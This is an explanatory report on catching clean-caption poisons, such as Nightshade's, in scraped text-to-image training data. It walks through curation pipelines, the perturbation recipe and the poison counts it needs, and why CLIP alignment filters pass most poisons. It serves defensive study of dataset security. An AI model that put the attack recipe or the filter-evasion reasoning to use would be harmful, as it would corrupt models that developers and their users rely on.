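# Detecting concept-targeted poisons in text-to-image training data

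## What happens to a scraped image before a model trains on it?

A text-to-image model is a program that draws a picture from a written description. Developers train these models on hundreds of millions or billions of images, most of which they scrape, or copy automatically, from public web pages along with any accompanying text. Anyone who posts images online can therefore put material into the training data. In data poisoning, a person deliberately publishes images that will teach the model something false.

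A dirty-label poison is an image whose caption visibly does not match it, such as a picture of a cat captioned "a dog". A clean-caption poison is harder to find. It looks like an ordinary photograph of a dog, and its caption mentions a dog, but the poisoner has changed the pixels very slightly. A model trained on enough such images draws a cat when a user asks for a dog. In this example, "dog" is the targeted concept, "cat" is the destination concept, and the small pixel change is the perturbation.

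An organisation that wants to catch such images before training already runs every scraped image through a curation pipeline, a series of filtering, deduplication and captioning steps. Several companies have published theirs in detail. These steps determine what the organisation measures about an image before training, and therefore where a poison might already fail or get through.

### How a model learns from a picture and its caption

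Most current image generators are latent diffusion models. Their image encoder compresses each image into a much smaller grid of numbers called a latent. This encoder is one half of a variational autoencoder (VAE), and the other half, the decoder, turns a latent back into pixels. A text encoder converts the caption into numbers. The diffusion network, the largest part of the model, learns to connect the caption's numbers to the image's latent.

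Alibaba's Qwen team gives a full account of one such model in the *Qwen-Image Technical Report* (2025). Its encoder shrinks each side of the picture by a factor of eight and keeps 16 numbers at every remaining position. A colour image of 256 by 256 pixels, which holds 196,608 values, becomes a latent of 16,384. Call that latent x₀. For each training step the program generates random noise x₁ of the same shape, picks a number t between 0 and 1, and blends the two:

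x_t = t·x₀ + (1 − t)·x₁

The diffusion network receives the blend, the value of t and the encoded caption h. Its task is to predict the difference between picture and noise, x₀ − x₁, and the training loss is the squared error of that prediction:

loss = ‖f(x_t, t, h) − (x₀ − x₁)‖²

Training adjusts the network's parameters to reduce this error on average. When t is close to 0, the blend is nearly all noise, so the caption is almost the only clue to what the picture contained. The network can lower its error there only by learning what latents captioned "dog", for example, tend to have in common. To produce a new image, the program starts from pure noise and moves step by step in the direction the network predicts. The decoder then turns the result into pixels.

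An encoder converts each training image into a latent, and the diffusion network receives only the latent. If a perturbation shifts a dog photograph's latent towards that of a cat, the network learns from the shifted latent, regardless of how the photograph looks to a person. The encoder is often publicly known. The Qwen team used a frozen copy of the encoder from the video model Wan-2.1. MOSS-Image uses FLUX.2's public encoder, according to the *MOSS-Image Technical Report* (2026). For *Mage-Flow* (2026), Microsoft's team trained an encoder that needs less compute, but trained it to imitate FLUX.2's latents. A poisoner can download FLUX.2's encoder and measure how a perturbation changes an image's latent.

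Curation relies on two other kinds of network, which process the image separately from the generator's encoder. CLIP is a family of models that map images and texts into one space, turning each into a list of numbers called an embedding or vector. During training, the model receives a batch of image-caption pairs and learns to tell the right caption for each image from the others in the batch (Gupta and Passerone, 2026, *Securing Self-supervised Data Curation for Foundation Models Robustness*). Afterwards, the vectors for a photograph of a dog and the words "a dog" lie close together. The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity, u·v / (‖u‖‖v‖), which is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The cosine similarity between an image and its own caption is called the alignment score.

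Engineers also use CLIP-type models as improvised detectors. The pipeline in *WaiT for the Signal* (2026) uses one such model, SigLIP 2, to compare each image with phrases such as "an image with a watermark" and "a clean photograph without watermarks", then converts the similarities into a probability.

A vision-language model (VLM) takes an image and writes text about it. Pipelines use VLMs mainly as captioners. The Qwen team has a standing instruction for its captioner to describe the objects in the picture, with their attributes and relations, and to transcribe any visible text. In the same pass, the VLM also reports the image's type and style, any watermarks, and anything that spoils the image, such as a QR code.

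### From the web page to the training set

A blog might post a photograph of a dog with the text "Our dog Biscuit on the beach" in the page's code. The photograph and its text may then enter a training set through LAION, an open collection of image-text pairs. Gupta and Passerone describe how programs search Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, for images with text attached, download them, and keep the pairs with a high enough CLIP alignment score. The LAION-5B dataset contains 5.85 billion of the roughly 12 to 15 billion pairs downloaded.

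Developers who use such collections filter them again. In *MONET*, Aubin, Quintana and colleagues (2026) describe cutting 2.9 billion raw pairs, nearly all from LAION and a similar collection called COYO, to an open dataset of 103.8 million. Microsoft's team reduced about 10 billion pairs to 1.3 billion for Mage-Flow. The Qwen team gives no totals beyond "billions", but it describes seven stages of filtering, which it applied one after another as training went on.

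| Qwen-Image stage | What the team removed or added |
|---|---|
| 1. Initial curation | Removed corrupted and abnormally small files, images under 256 pixels, duplicates, and sexual, violent or otherwise offensive content |
| 2. Image quality | Removed rotated, blurred, over-bright, dark or oversaturated images, near-empty images, and textures so complex that they suggest noise |
| 3. Image-text alignment | Removed web captions that do not match the image, and overlong or broken captions; added captions by a VLM |
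| 4. Text rendering | Removed images with very dense or very small text; added synthetic images of text |
| 5. High resolution | Removed images with bad exposure, compression artefacts, poor composition, watermarks, QR codes or barcodes |
| 6. Category balance | Removed faces behind blur or mosaics; added portraits and images for weak categories |
| 7. Multi-scale training | Kept only the best-looking images in each category |

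**Sample-level filters.** The first checks score each image on its own. Microsoft's team first checks that the file is intact, large enough, the right way up, and no more than ten times as long as it is wide. It then checks the content for brightness, saturation, sharpness, entropy, texture, watermarks, amount of text, and sexual content. Entropy measures how varied the pixels are, and a low value suggests a nearly blank picture. Another score, the aesthetic score, is a model's estimate of how attractive an image is.

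Resolution and aesthetic filters remove most scraped images. Aubin and colleagues started with about 2.8 billion images from LAION and COYO and dropped those below 512 by 512 pixels or with an aesthetic score under 5.0, which left about 91 million, or roughly 3 percent. They then added several smaller sources and some synthetic images, bringing the pool to 121.1 million. All the later filters together removed only 14 percent of that pool. A poisoner who starts with a large, attractive photograph therefore has a good chance of passing the resolution and aesthetic filters, unless the perturbation itself lowers the aesthetic score.

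Two of the Qwen team's quality filters might catch a heavily perturbed image. The texture filter targets patterns that look like noise, and the saturation filter targets colours that suggest digital manipulation. But these filters discard images with extreme values, and a poisoner tries to keep the change nearly invisible, so there is little reason to expect them to catch many poisoned images.

**Deduplication.** The web holds many copies of the same picture, and a model that trains on one picture too often may memorise it. One of the two ways Aubin and colleagues searched for copies was perceptual hashing, which turns an image grey, shrinks it to 32 by 32 pixels and keeps only the 64 coarsest components of its pattern of light and dark. Each component becomes one bit, depending on whether it lies above or below the median, and two images count as copies if few of the 64 bits differ. The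 hash leaves out fine detail, so images that differ only in compression or minor pixel changes get almost the same hash. This removed about 19.7 million images within individual sources and another 1.94 million across sources.

Hashing fails when someone has flipped or cropped the copy, so the team also used SSCD, a network trained to recognise copies, which gives each image a vector of 512 numbers. They looked up the 64 nearest neighbours of every image and merged any pair with a cosine similarity of 0.75 or more, which removed another 5.22 million images. Microsoft's team used the same network but merged only pairs above 0.9.

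If a scraper collects both the original dog photograph and a poisoned copy, deduplication will probably match them, since the perturbation changes the pixels only slightly, and keep only one. The SSCD step in MONET keeps the copy with the best resolution and aesthetic score. These criteria are unrelated to poisoning, so the copy it keeps may well be the poisoned one. If the original never appeared online, deduplication has no original to match the poisoned image against.

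**Alignment filtering.** The next step checks whether the text matches the image. The Qwen team used two CLIP-type models, Chinese CLIP and SigLIP 2, to remove mismatches among captions from the web, but did not apply them to captions written by its own VLM. *Mage-Flow* names an alignment filter only for the last and smallest training set. MONET lists no alignment cut-off among its own stages, though its LAION images had already passed one.

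Some teams now use larger models for this check. In *Nemotron-Labs-VisualCreation* (2026), a VLM from the Qwen3.5 family filters out captions that do not match their images. *Symbiotic-MoE* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares the generated caption with the people, brands and landmarks that a separate program has identified in the image, and keeps only the pairs that agree. All of these checks suit dirty-label poisons, where the caption visibly mismatches the image, but they can find little wrong with Biscuit's caption, because it is true.

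**Recaptioning.** Most current pipelines also replace or supplement the scraped caption with one written by a VLM, because web captions are often poor. One image in MONET shows a desk with a potted plant, pencils and a card about helium, but its original caption is only the product title of an art print. Aubin and colleagues gave each image up to four new captions, each from a different VLM, because relying on one captioner narrows the range of prompts that the trained model handles well. Microsoft's team had one VLM describe each image at four levels of detail, from a bare phrase to a description of lighting and viewpoint.

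Developers often keep the old captions alongside the new ones. The Qwen team kept a share of them because its VLM could not name every plant or cartoon character. The MOSS-Image developers sample the original caption 20 percent of the time when an image has both. So a model may train on the blog photograph once with "Our dog Biscuit on the beach" and another time with something like "a brown dog runs along wet sand". As long as the captioner also recognises a dog, the word "dog" stays paired with the image's latent.

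**Tighter thresholds.** Training usually moves from small images to large ones, and the filters tighten along the way. The figures for Mage-Flow show how far:

| Mage-Flow stage | Images | Minimum aesthetic score | Watermark score must be below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 pixels | 1.2 billion | 4.5 | 0.5 |
| 512 pixels | 600 million | 5.5 | 0.3 |
| 1,024 pixels | 300 million | 6.0 | 0.1 |
| Fine-tuning | 150 million | 6.5 | 0.05 |

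The limits on sexual content and visible text stay the same throughout. *From Corpora to Co-Evolving Capabilities* (2026) also sets loose thresholds early on to preserve variety and strict ones later for quality. An image that meets the thresholds for the last set also meets the earlier ones, so the model may train on it at every stage. Tightening the thresholds therefore helps a poisoner whose image passes the strictest ones.

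Some developers filter less aggressively. The MOSS-Image team removed duplicates and AI-generated pictures from about 5 billion images, which left 3 billion, and filtered no further. It had tested an extra filter for size, shape, brightness, saturation, entropy, watermarks and naturalness on 1.18 billion LAION images, keeping 43 percent of them. A small model trained on the filtered images scored 0.624 on GenEval, which tests whether the requested objects appear, against 0.648 without the filter. The filter also lowered the model's score on OneIG, a broader benchmark, from 0.436 to 0.348, and its score for rendering text from 0.52 to 0.12. Scores on a third benchmark hardly changed.

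Aubin and colleagues found the reverse, with a model trained on MONET outperforming the same model trained on an equally large random sample of the raw pool. Both results can be right because the experiments differ. The MOSS-Image team had already deduplicated and recaptioned its baseline, so its experiment tests only a set of crude quality rules, whereas the MONET comparison seems to change the filters and the captions together. Each result rests on one training run per dataset. Still, the MOSS-Image result gives a developer good reason to treat every discarded image as a loss, and a poison detector would discard more of them.

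After an image passes the filters, the generator's encoder computes its latent. The Qwen team does this on the machines that prepare data for training. Aubin and colleagues include a precomputed latent with each image so that others can train without processing the pixels again. None of the filters that the three teams list operates on the latent, which is what a clean-caption poisoner tries to change.

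### Does any pipeline test for perturbations?

A search of published pipelines, including those of Qwen-Image, Mage-Flow, MONET, MOSS-Image and Symbiotic-MoE, found none that reports a test for adversarial perturbations. A narrower search for pipelines that screen for Nightshade or Glaze, two free tools that add such perturbations to artists' images, also found none. This is weak evidence about what companies do in private. A developer with a working poison detector would have reason to keep it secret, since a poisoner who knows the test can design around it.

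The closest thing to a poison filter in the literature is a proposal by Gupta and Passerone to place a "Poisoned Data Detector" between curation and training. They argue that LAION-style pipelines are open to poisoning because they take in so much unvetted material. Their detector feeds embeddings from an existing model, ImageBind, to simple classifiers, and they evaluated it on 176,200 images with three kinds of adversarial attack. The experiment used prepared datasets, and the detector is still some way from a working filter for billions of scraped images.

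### How to score a detector

Judging any such detector takes four numbers. Suppose that an organisation screens 1,000 scraped images, of which 20 are poisons, with this result:

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisons | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| Clean images | 49 | 931 | 980 |
| Total | 65 | 935 | 1,000 |

The base rate is the share of screened images that are poisons, here 20 in 1,000, or 2 percent. Recall, also called the true positive rate, is the share of poisons that the detector flags, here 16 of 20, or 80 percent. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of clean images that it flags, here 49 of 980, or 5 percent. Precision is the share of flagged images that are poisons, here 16 of 65, or about 25 percent.

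Most detectors produce a score, and the user chooses the threshold. A stricter threshold catches more poisons but also discards more clean images. Aubin and colleagues accepted this tradeoff when they filtered out sexual content. They removed any image that at least one of three detectors flagged, which raised recall but also discarded some harmless images, including photographs of sculptures and paintings.

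Recall and FPR describe the detector at a given threshold. Precision depends on the base rate as well:

precision = (recall × base rate) / (recall × base rate + FPR × (1 − base rate))

Suppose only 2 of the 1,000 images are poisons, and recall stays at 80 percent and FPR at 5 percent. The detector still flags about 50 clean images, and its precision drops to about 3 percent. On a laboratory test set that is half poisons and half clean images, the same detector would have a precision of 94 percent.

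## How can an image with a truthful caption poison a concept?

A few hundred poisoned images in a collection of 600 million can change what a model draws for one word, because the model learns that word mainly from images whose captions mention it or something close to it. Someone who wants to corrupt "dog" has to outweigh the other pictures of dogs, but the millions of pictures of unrelated things, such as kitchens and churches, hardly matter.

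### Most words have few pictures

Nightshade's developers, a group at the University of Chicago, call this concept sparsity. They measured it in LAION-Aesthetic, a subset of LAION with about 600 million image-caption pairs, selected for attractive images. More than 92 percent of the concepts each appeared with less than 0.04 percent of the images, or fewer than about 240,000.

In *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) independently found the same pattern. They searched five datasets, including LAION-Aesthetics, for 4,029 concepts, using a word index for the captions and a tagging program for the images. In every dataset, a large fraction of the concepts was rare. The concepts' frequencies also correlated strongly across datasets, even though the datasets were collected and filtered differently. A poisoner can therefore use a public dataset to estimate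 how common a word is in a company's private one.

The same study found that a model's performance on a concept rises by a roughly constant amount with each tenfold increase in the number of examples. Models therefore learn rare concepts weakly, which probably makes those concepts easier to overwrite, though Udandarao and colleagues did not test poisoning.

### From false captions to altered pixels

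The simplest way to exploit sparsity is a dirty-label attack, such as posting pictures of cats captioned "a dog". Nightshade first tests this on a model trained from scratch on 1 million pairs. With 500 mismatched pairs for a concept, the model drew the wrong thing 77 percent of the time according to a CLIP classifier, and 82 percent according to human raters. With 1,000 pairs, the figures rose to 92 and 98 percent. But the alignment filters in current pipelines are meant to remove such mismatched pairs.

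A clean-caption poison trains the model on much the same false association as a dirty-label poison, but its image visibly matches its caption. Ding, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Implosion in Text-to-Image Generative Models*, a later paper from the same laboratory, use the example of a bird and a chandelier to explain the difference. In both attacks, the model receives the word "bird" together with the latent features of a chandelier. Those features come from a real picture of a chandelier in the dirty-label attack, and from a slightly altered picture of a bird in the clean-caption attack.

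To turn "dog" into "cat", Nightshade builds each poison in three steps:

1. It takes a natural photograph of a dog, x, with a caption that is mainly about the dog. A caption that also describes a sofa and a birthday party would spread the effect over other words.
2. It has an existing image generator draw a cat from a short prompt such as "a photo of a cat". The result is the anchor image, a.
3. It searches for a perturbation δ that brings the features of the altered dog as close as possible to those of the anchor, while the altered dog still looks like the original.

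With E as the generator's image encoder, the third step is

minimise distance(E(x + δ), E(a)), subject to LPIPS(x + δ, x) < 0.07

The program works out how a small change to each pixel would affect the distance, adjusts the pixels accordingly, and repeats this many times. LPIPS measures how different two images look. It passes both through a network trained to recognise objects and compares the network's internal responses, so identical images score 0. The limit of 0.07 is the perceptual budget, the largest visible change the poisoner allows. A larger budget would let the latent move further towards the cat, but people would be more likely to notice the change.

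The anchors are cat images generated from one short prompt. They are more alike than photographs of cats, which would vary in pose, lighting and background, so the poisoned dog images all pull the word "dog" in nearly the same direction. *Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models* (2025) also describes this method, with a synthetic target, a shift in latent or feature space, and a limit on visible distortion.

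The recipe requires an encoder close to the one the victim will use. Ding and colleagues point out that developers normally keep the encoder fixed while they train the diffusion network, and reuse it across versions. All the Stable Diffusion 1 models share one encoder, and Stable Diffusion 2 kept it, so a perturbation computed for Stable Diffusion 1 has exactly the same effect on the latent in Stable Diffusion 2. SDXL, a larger successor, has an encoder of the same design, but its developers retrained it.

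### What the model learns from a poisoned dog

Suppose the blog photograph of Biscuit on the beach is such a poison and has passed the filters. The diffusion network then receives a cat-like latent mixed with noise, along with the text "Our dog Biscuit on the beach".

At t = 0, where the mixture is pure noise x₁ and the caption is the only clue, the guess with the lowest average error is

(average latent for this caption) − x₁

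If a share p of the images captioned "dog" have cat-like latents, the average latent for that caption becomes roughly (1 − p) × dog + p × cat, so each poison moves it slightly towards cat. Generation starts from pure noise, so a change in the program's early guesses can shift the whole image towards a cat.

This arithmetic explains the direction of the effect but not its size. If 2 percent of the dog images were poisons, a model that reproduced the proportions in its data would draw about two cats for every hundred requests for a dog. Nightshade's developers found that poisons in about that proportion could make most outputs wrong, which they attribute to the poisons' consistency. Clean pictures of dogs differ in breed, pose and setting, and their captions mention many other things, so their influences on the network partly cancel. The poisons have similar captions and similar targets, so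 their influences add up. This explanation is plausible, but Ding and colleagues describe the original findings as entirely empirical.

Ding and colleagues look for the mechanism in cross-attention, the part of the diffusion network that links words to regions of the image. They model training as matching a map of word meanings to a map of visual features, using the training pairs as examples. They prove that, in this model, the matching gets harder as more concepts are poisoned. This explains the effect of attacking many words at once better than it explains why a few poisons are enough to corrupt one word.

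### How many poisons it takes

Nightshade tested its attack on a latent diffusion model trained from scratch on 1 million image-caption pairs, and on three pretrained models, including Stable Diffusion 2 and SDXL, each updated on 100,000 further pairs. It poisoned common objects and artistic styles, then prompted the models for the poisoned concepts and counted how often the output was wrong.

On the pretrained models, 750 dirty-label pairs produced wrong images about 85 percent of the time. Nightshade reached the same rate on SDXL with 100 poisons, and 97 percent with 300. Across the experiments, 50 poisons often produced a success rate of 70 to 80 percent. Some outputs counted as correct were malformed, such as a dog with six legs.

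The figure of 100 poisons depends on the size of the experiment. If a concept appears in 0.04 percent of images, a random sample of 100,000 pairs contains about 40 pictures of it. A hundred poisons would outnumber them, so most of the images the model trained on for that word during the update would be poisons. The pretrained models had learned the concepts from far more images, but the poisons only had to compete with the images in the update.

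In a test more useful to builders of large training sets, the developers varied the amount of clean data and found that the number of poisons needed for a successful attack grew in proportion to it. On average, the attack needed poisons equal to about 2 percent of the clean images related to the concept. A concept with 240,000 images in LAION-Aesthetic would therefore take 4,800 poisons. In a set the size of Mage-Flow's 1.3 billion pairs, a concept at the same frequency would have 520,000 images and take 10,400 poisons. In both cases, the poisons make up about eight in every million images in the whole set. The figures for both sets are extrapolations, since the largest training run in the experiments used a million pairs.

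Fewer poisoned images are needed for a rarer word. If a concept has 5,000 images in the collection, 2 percent is 100 poisoned images, which one person could make and post. The most exposed concepts are therefore likely to be obscure, such as a minor artist's name or an unusual breed of dog. Poisoning a common word like "dog" takes an organised effort.

The poison also affects words that the attacker didn't target. The text encoder gives "dog", "puppy" and "wolf" similar numbers, so changing the network's response to one of them tends to change its response to the others. With 100 poisons, SDXL generated wrong images 85 percent of the time for the targeted concept, 76 percent for the concepts closest in meaning, and about 5 percent for distant concepts. Poisons for "fantasy art" also damaged images of dragons and images in the style of Michael Whelan, a fantasy painter. A user therefore cannot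 avoid the damage by replacing the poisoned word with a synonym, and a developer who notices faulty images of puppies may have to look for the cause among training images of dogs.

When the developers poisoned 250 concepts in SDXL at once, the model could no longer produce meaningful images, even for words they had not attacked. Ding and colleagues call this implosion. They found that clean-caption poisons also cause it, although an attacker has to poison more concepts to do as much damage as with dirty-label poisons. They also found that traditional defences could neither prevent implosion nor repair it efficiently, and that the practical remedy was to go back to a copy of the model saved before the attack. A company that trains from scratch on poisoned data may have no such copy, which makes detection before training more valuable.

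### Do the results hold for current models?

The people who built the attack ran the original experiments, using models from 2022 and 2023 and training runs far below commercial scale. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) ran a small independent test in *Enhancing Variational Autoencoders with Smooth Robust Latent Encoding*. They used Nightshade's official code on eight pairs of concepts, such as cake to car and cat to dog, and fine-tuned a pretrained diffusion model on 10,000 images from LAION-Aesthetic. With the standard Stable Diffusion encoder, the attack succeeded easily, even when poisons were a small share of the data.

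Lee and colleagues then replaced the encoder with one they had trained to give a perturbed image nearly the same latent as the original. The attack mostly failed, even with perturbations strong enough to see. Because the comparison was designed to change the encoder, this is good evidence that the poison works through the latent.

The replication has weaknesses. In one series of tests, Lee and colleagues mixed in 100 poisons, about 1 percent of a training set of 10,000 and more than a thousand times the share estimated above for a web-scale attack. They limited how much each pixel value could change instead of using LPIPS, which gave more stable results but a more visible perturbation. They also counted an attack as successful if the output's CLIP similarity to the requested concept fell below 0.25, so a shapeless cake counts as a success just as a car does.

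A search found no replications of Nightshade on current architectures. The Nightshade team's *Download Nightshade* (2024) dates version 1.0 of the free tool to January 2024 and a bug fix to that April. Qwen-Image came out in August 2025 and FLUX.2 in November 2025, and their encoders differ from those of the early Stable Diffusion models. The 2024 tool's alterations may shift images' representations much less in these newer encoders. A poisoner could avoid this problem by computing new perturbations for FLUX.2's public encoder.

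Many developers now finish training with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which adjusts the model towards images that people prefer. *The Alignment Illusion* (Duan, Yao and colleagues, 2025) surveys 14 image models and finds this step in every model with a public technical report since August 2025. Duan and colleagues poisoned Stable Diffusion 3.5 during fine-tuning so that it drew Donald Trump when asked for a joker. When they then applied clean RLHF, the poison's effect steadily faded.

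Relying on clean RLHF would be risky, because the researchers used varied prompts about jokers, the very concept they had poisoned. A developer who does not know which concept is under attack would spread the correction across thousands of concepts. The same researchers also poisoned the preference data with images that look harmless but have the features of another concept, and reached success rates of up to 96.88 percent on SDXL and Stable Diffusion 3.5. Feature manipulation therefore still works against newer image generators, though this attack enters through human preference ratings and needs far fewer examples than a scraped training set contains.

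Average success rates also hide differences between targets. *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?* (2025) argues that averaging over random targets mixes easy ones with hard ones, and finds that such attacks work much less well on the hard ones. It proposes measures that a defender can compute from clean training, without carrying out an attack, to find the most vulnerable targets. Nightshade's 85 percent average may likewise combine some concepts that are very easy to poison with others that are hard to poison.

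In *Customization under Fire*, a study of malicious add-ons for image models, Chen, He and colleagues (2026) consider it impractical to assume that an attacker can manipulate massive public datasets, and cite Nightshade as an example. Their objection is stronger for common words than for rare ones. Anyone can post images where a scraper will find them, but 4,800 poisons for one concept must all survive filters that discard most scraped images. A free tool lets thousands of people contribute, but their images reinforce one another only if they target the same word and push it in a similar direction. One determined person could, however, poison a concept that has only a few thousand clean images.

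### What a detector could observe

An organisation can examine six things to find these images before training. For each, the table lists what might in principle distinguish a poisoned image of a dog.

| What to examine | What might give the poison away |
|---|---|
| Pixels | A faint pattern that ordinary photographs lack |
| Caption | Very little, since it is true, though it may be unusually focused on one concept |
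| Match between image and caption | A low alignment score, if the perturbation affects CLIP as well as the generator's encoder |
| Features | A latent that resembles a cat's, while other networks still recognise a dog |
| Effect on training | An unusual training loss, or a small trial model that begins to draw cats |
| Count per concept | More images for one word than other collections would lead one to expect |

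*LightShed* (Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues, 2025) shows that a trained detector can recognise the pixel pattern. If a model later writes a new caption for the image, that caption might be false, because an attacker can design a perturbation to mislead the captioning model.

Counting takes the least work of the six, since an index of caption words is enough for a first estimate. Udandarao and colleagues found similar concept frequencies across web collections, so a scraper could compare a new crawl with an older one and inspect any word whose share has jumped. This might expose a crude attack on a rare concept, where 100 new images could double the total. It would be much less useful against an attacker who stays near the 2 percent threshold, because 4,800 extra pictures among 240,000 are easily lost in the ordinary variation between crawls. Udandarao and colleagues also found many pairs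 in which a concept appears in only the picture or only the text, so a count from captions alone can be wrong by more than the poisons would add.

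## Why do image-text alignment scores pass these poisons?

Most curation pipelines already compare scraped images with their captions, which removes most dirty-label poisons but is much less effective against clean-caption ones. Nightshade reports that more than half of its poison images passed this filter, and that the attack then worked nearly as well as it had without the filter.

### The score and the cut-off

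An alignment filter computes the cosine similarity between the CLIP vectors of an image and its caption. It keeps the pair only if this score reaches a chosen cut-off.

The score can reach 1, but good matches usually score near 0.3. *On the Feasibility of Poisoning Text-to-Image AI Models via Adversarial Mislabeling* (Wu, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2025) reports an average of 0.31 for ordinary images with captions from a VLM. *Nightshade* (Shan, Ding and colleagues, 2023) reports 0.33 for images from an unpoisoned SDXL and 0.20 for a model that outputs random noise, so a filter has to separate good matches from bad ones within that narrow range.

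*LAION-400M* (2021) uses a cut-off of 0.3, chosen by inspecting examples. The much larger *LAION-5B* (2022) lowers it to 0.28 for English captions and 0.26 for all others. DataComp, a testbed for dataset filters, keeps the best-scoring 30 percent of its pairs. According to *Who's in and who's out?* (2024), that corresponds to a cut-off of 0.281 with one CLIP model and 0.243 with a larger one, so a cut-off means little unless you know which model produced the scores.

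Wu and colleagues put the typical cut-off at 0.2, citing the LAION-5B paper, although the cut-offs in that paper are higher. Some developers do go as low as 0.2. The pipeline in *Yuan-TecSwin* (2025), for example, drops pairs scored below 0.20 by a multilingual CLIP model. If that model's scale resembles the one Shan and colleagues used, such a filter removes only pairs that match no better than noise.

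The following example uses invented scores within the range that these papers report. All three images have the caption "Our dog Biscuit on the beach".

| Image | Score | Cut-off 0.20 | Cut-off 0.28 | Cut-off 0.30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean photograph of Biscuit | 0.31 | Kept | Kept | Kept |
| Photograph of a cat on a beach (dirty-label poison) | 0.22 | Kept | Removed | Removed |
| Altered photograph of Biscuit (clean-caption poison) | 0.29 | Kept | Kept | Removed |

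The cat passes the loosest cut-off because the picture does show a beach, which makes half of its caption true. At 0.28, LAION's cut-off for English, the filter removes the cat but keeps the poisoned dog. A cut-off of 0.30 removes both, but if clean pairs average 0.31, it also discards a large share of them.

A poisoner can also choose photographs that already score well. *Silent Branding Attack* (2025) describes a different kind of poison, which inserts a company's logo into otherwise normal pictures. The logo hardly affects the alignment score, so a poisoner who starts from high-scoring images gets past the filter easily. Similarly, a photograph of Biscuit that starts at 0.36 could lose several hundredths to the perturbation and still pass every cut-off in the table.

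### What the filter caught

To test alignment filtering, Shan and colleagues made 300 poisons for each concept they attacked, covering both objects and artistic styles. They set the cut-off so that the filter wrongly flagged 10 percent of clean LAION pairs.

| Type of poison | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Dirty-label | 89% | 91% |
| Nightshade | 47% | 63% |

A filter that flagged images at random would have caught only 10 percent of the poisons at this false positive rate, so the perturbation does weakly affect the alignment score.

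To estimate roughly how far poisons score below clean pairs, suppose that both sets of scores follow bell curves of the same width. To flag 10 percent of the clean pairs, the cut-off must lie 1.28 standard deviations below their average. If the same cut-off catches 47 percent of the Nightshade images, their average lies about 1.2 standard deviations below the clean average. For dirty-label poisons, the gap is about 2.5 standard deviations. On these assumptions, a nearly invisible perturbation lowers the score about half as much as pairing the caption with a completely different picture.

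Part of that gap may come from the choice of photographs rather than the perturbation, because the test compared poisons with a general sample of LAION, not with the same photographs before alteration. The clean sample had also already passed LAION's own filter, so flagging another tenth of it probably took a stricter cut-off than LAION's. If so, a scraper that uses LAION's cut-off would catch fewer than 47 percent of the poisons.

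The precision figures are even less informative. By the formula for precision, a precision of 63 percent would mean that about 27 percent of the images in the Nightshade test were poisons, and 91 percent would mean about 53 percent in the dirty-label test. Poisons make up a far smaller share of a web crawl, so precision at a 10 percent false positive rate would be far lower there than in either test.

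Removing all the flagged images reduced the attack's success rate by less than 4 percentage points. The filter removes about 141 of 300 poisons, leaving about 159. On SDXL, the attack succeeded 96 percent of the time with 200 poisons, one percentage point less than with 300, so the attacker could lose half the poisons with little effect on the success rate.

The filter would do more against an attacker who has barely enough poisons. Suppose the attack needs poisons equal to 2 percent of a concept's clean images, the average its developers found. The filter leaves 53 percent of the poisons and 90 percent of the clean images, so the attacker has to publish about 1.7 times as many poisons as before. For a concept with 240,000 clean images, that means about 8,200 poisons instead of 4,800. A dirty-label attacker would need about eight times as many as they would without the filter.

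### Why the score changes so little

Shan and colleagues explain the result by a mismatch between two encoders. The argument has four steps, some better supported than others:

1. The poisoner fits the perturbation to the generator's image encoder. This is true by design, and CLIP plays no part in the calculation.
2. CLIP's image encoder learned to match images with captions, not to compress them. The developers suggest that CLIP therefore depends more on high-level content and the generator's encoder more on fine detail, but they present this only as a possibility.
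3. The shift towards the cat transfers poorly from one encoder to the other. The low detection rate supports this. That the difference in training tasks causes the poor transfer is a conjecture, which the developers call likely.
4. CLIP therefore still places the altered photograph near the word "dog", and the score stays high. This follows from the poor transfer, but only as a tendency, since the filter did catch 47 percent of the poisons.

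Another of their experiments gives the conjecture some support. When they computed 200 poisons with one image generator and used them against another, the attack still succeeded 72 to 90 percent of the time, depending on the pair of models. The perturbations thus carried over between generators much better than to CLIP. But some of these generators have encoders of the same design, so the result may be due to similar networks as well as similar tasks. Wu and colleagues, who work in the same laboratory, later wrote that clean-caption poisons made for one model are likely to have little impact on others. That is hard to reconcile with a success rate of at least 72 percent, unless they meant less closely related models.

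There is also evidence that CLIP can be sensitive to such perturbations. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking and Red-Teaming Protective Perturbation in Personalized Diffusion Models*, studied alterations that people add to their portraits to prevent models from being trained to imitate them. Their default method, ASPL, changes each pixel value by at most 11 out of 255 and makes the image as hard as possible for a diffusion model to learn. CLIP placed the altered portraits further from phrases such as "a photo of a person's face" than it placed the originals, and a CLIP-based classifier was more likely to label the altered portraits as noise than as a person.

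ASPL, like Nightshade, was designed against a generator, yet it clearly changed the images' CLIP vectors. Fitting a perturbation to one network therefore does not guarantee that an image's CLIP vector will stay the same. However, ASPL disrupts learning in general, whereas Nightshade moves an image towards one concept under a limit on visible change, and Liu and colleagues did not test Nightshade.

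A more direct test would compare the CLIP vectors of the original dog image, the poisoned dog image and the generated cat image that served as its anchor. If the poisoned dog stays close to the original, the mismatch explanation holds. If it moves towards the cat, some of the false meaning has carried over to CLIP. If it moves away from both, as the portraits did, CLIP is responding to damage in the image, and the lower score is not evidence of the destination concept. The detection rates from the filter test are not enough to distinguish these cases.

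Li, Xiao and colleagues (2026) argue more broadly in *TraceGuard* that an alignment score measures whether a pair is plausible, but the harm comes from many pairs pushing the model in the same direction during training, and each of those pairs can look plausible on its own. Their filter therefore compares each pair with others in the dataset. For example, it finds the images most similar to the pair's image and measures how closely their captions match the pair's caption. Across 19 attack set-ups, it removed an average of 98.4 percent of the poisons and 5.4 percent of the clean pairs.

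Those attacks targeted CLIP-type models and VLMs, not image generators. The filter also relies on standard pretrained encoders. If the encoder still places the poisoned Biscuit among ordinary dogs, the neighbouring captions will mention dogs too, and this comparison will show nothing unusual.

### An alignment model for the generator's own latents

Based on their explanation, Shan and colleagues propose that a developer could customise an alignment model so that the perturbation affects it as strongly as it affects the generator. They leave this to future work.

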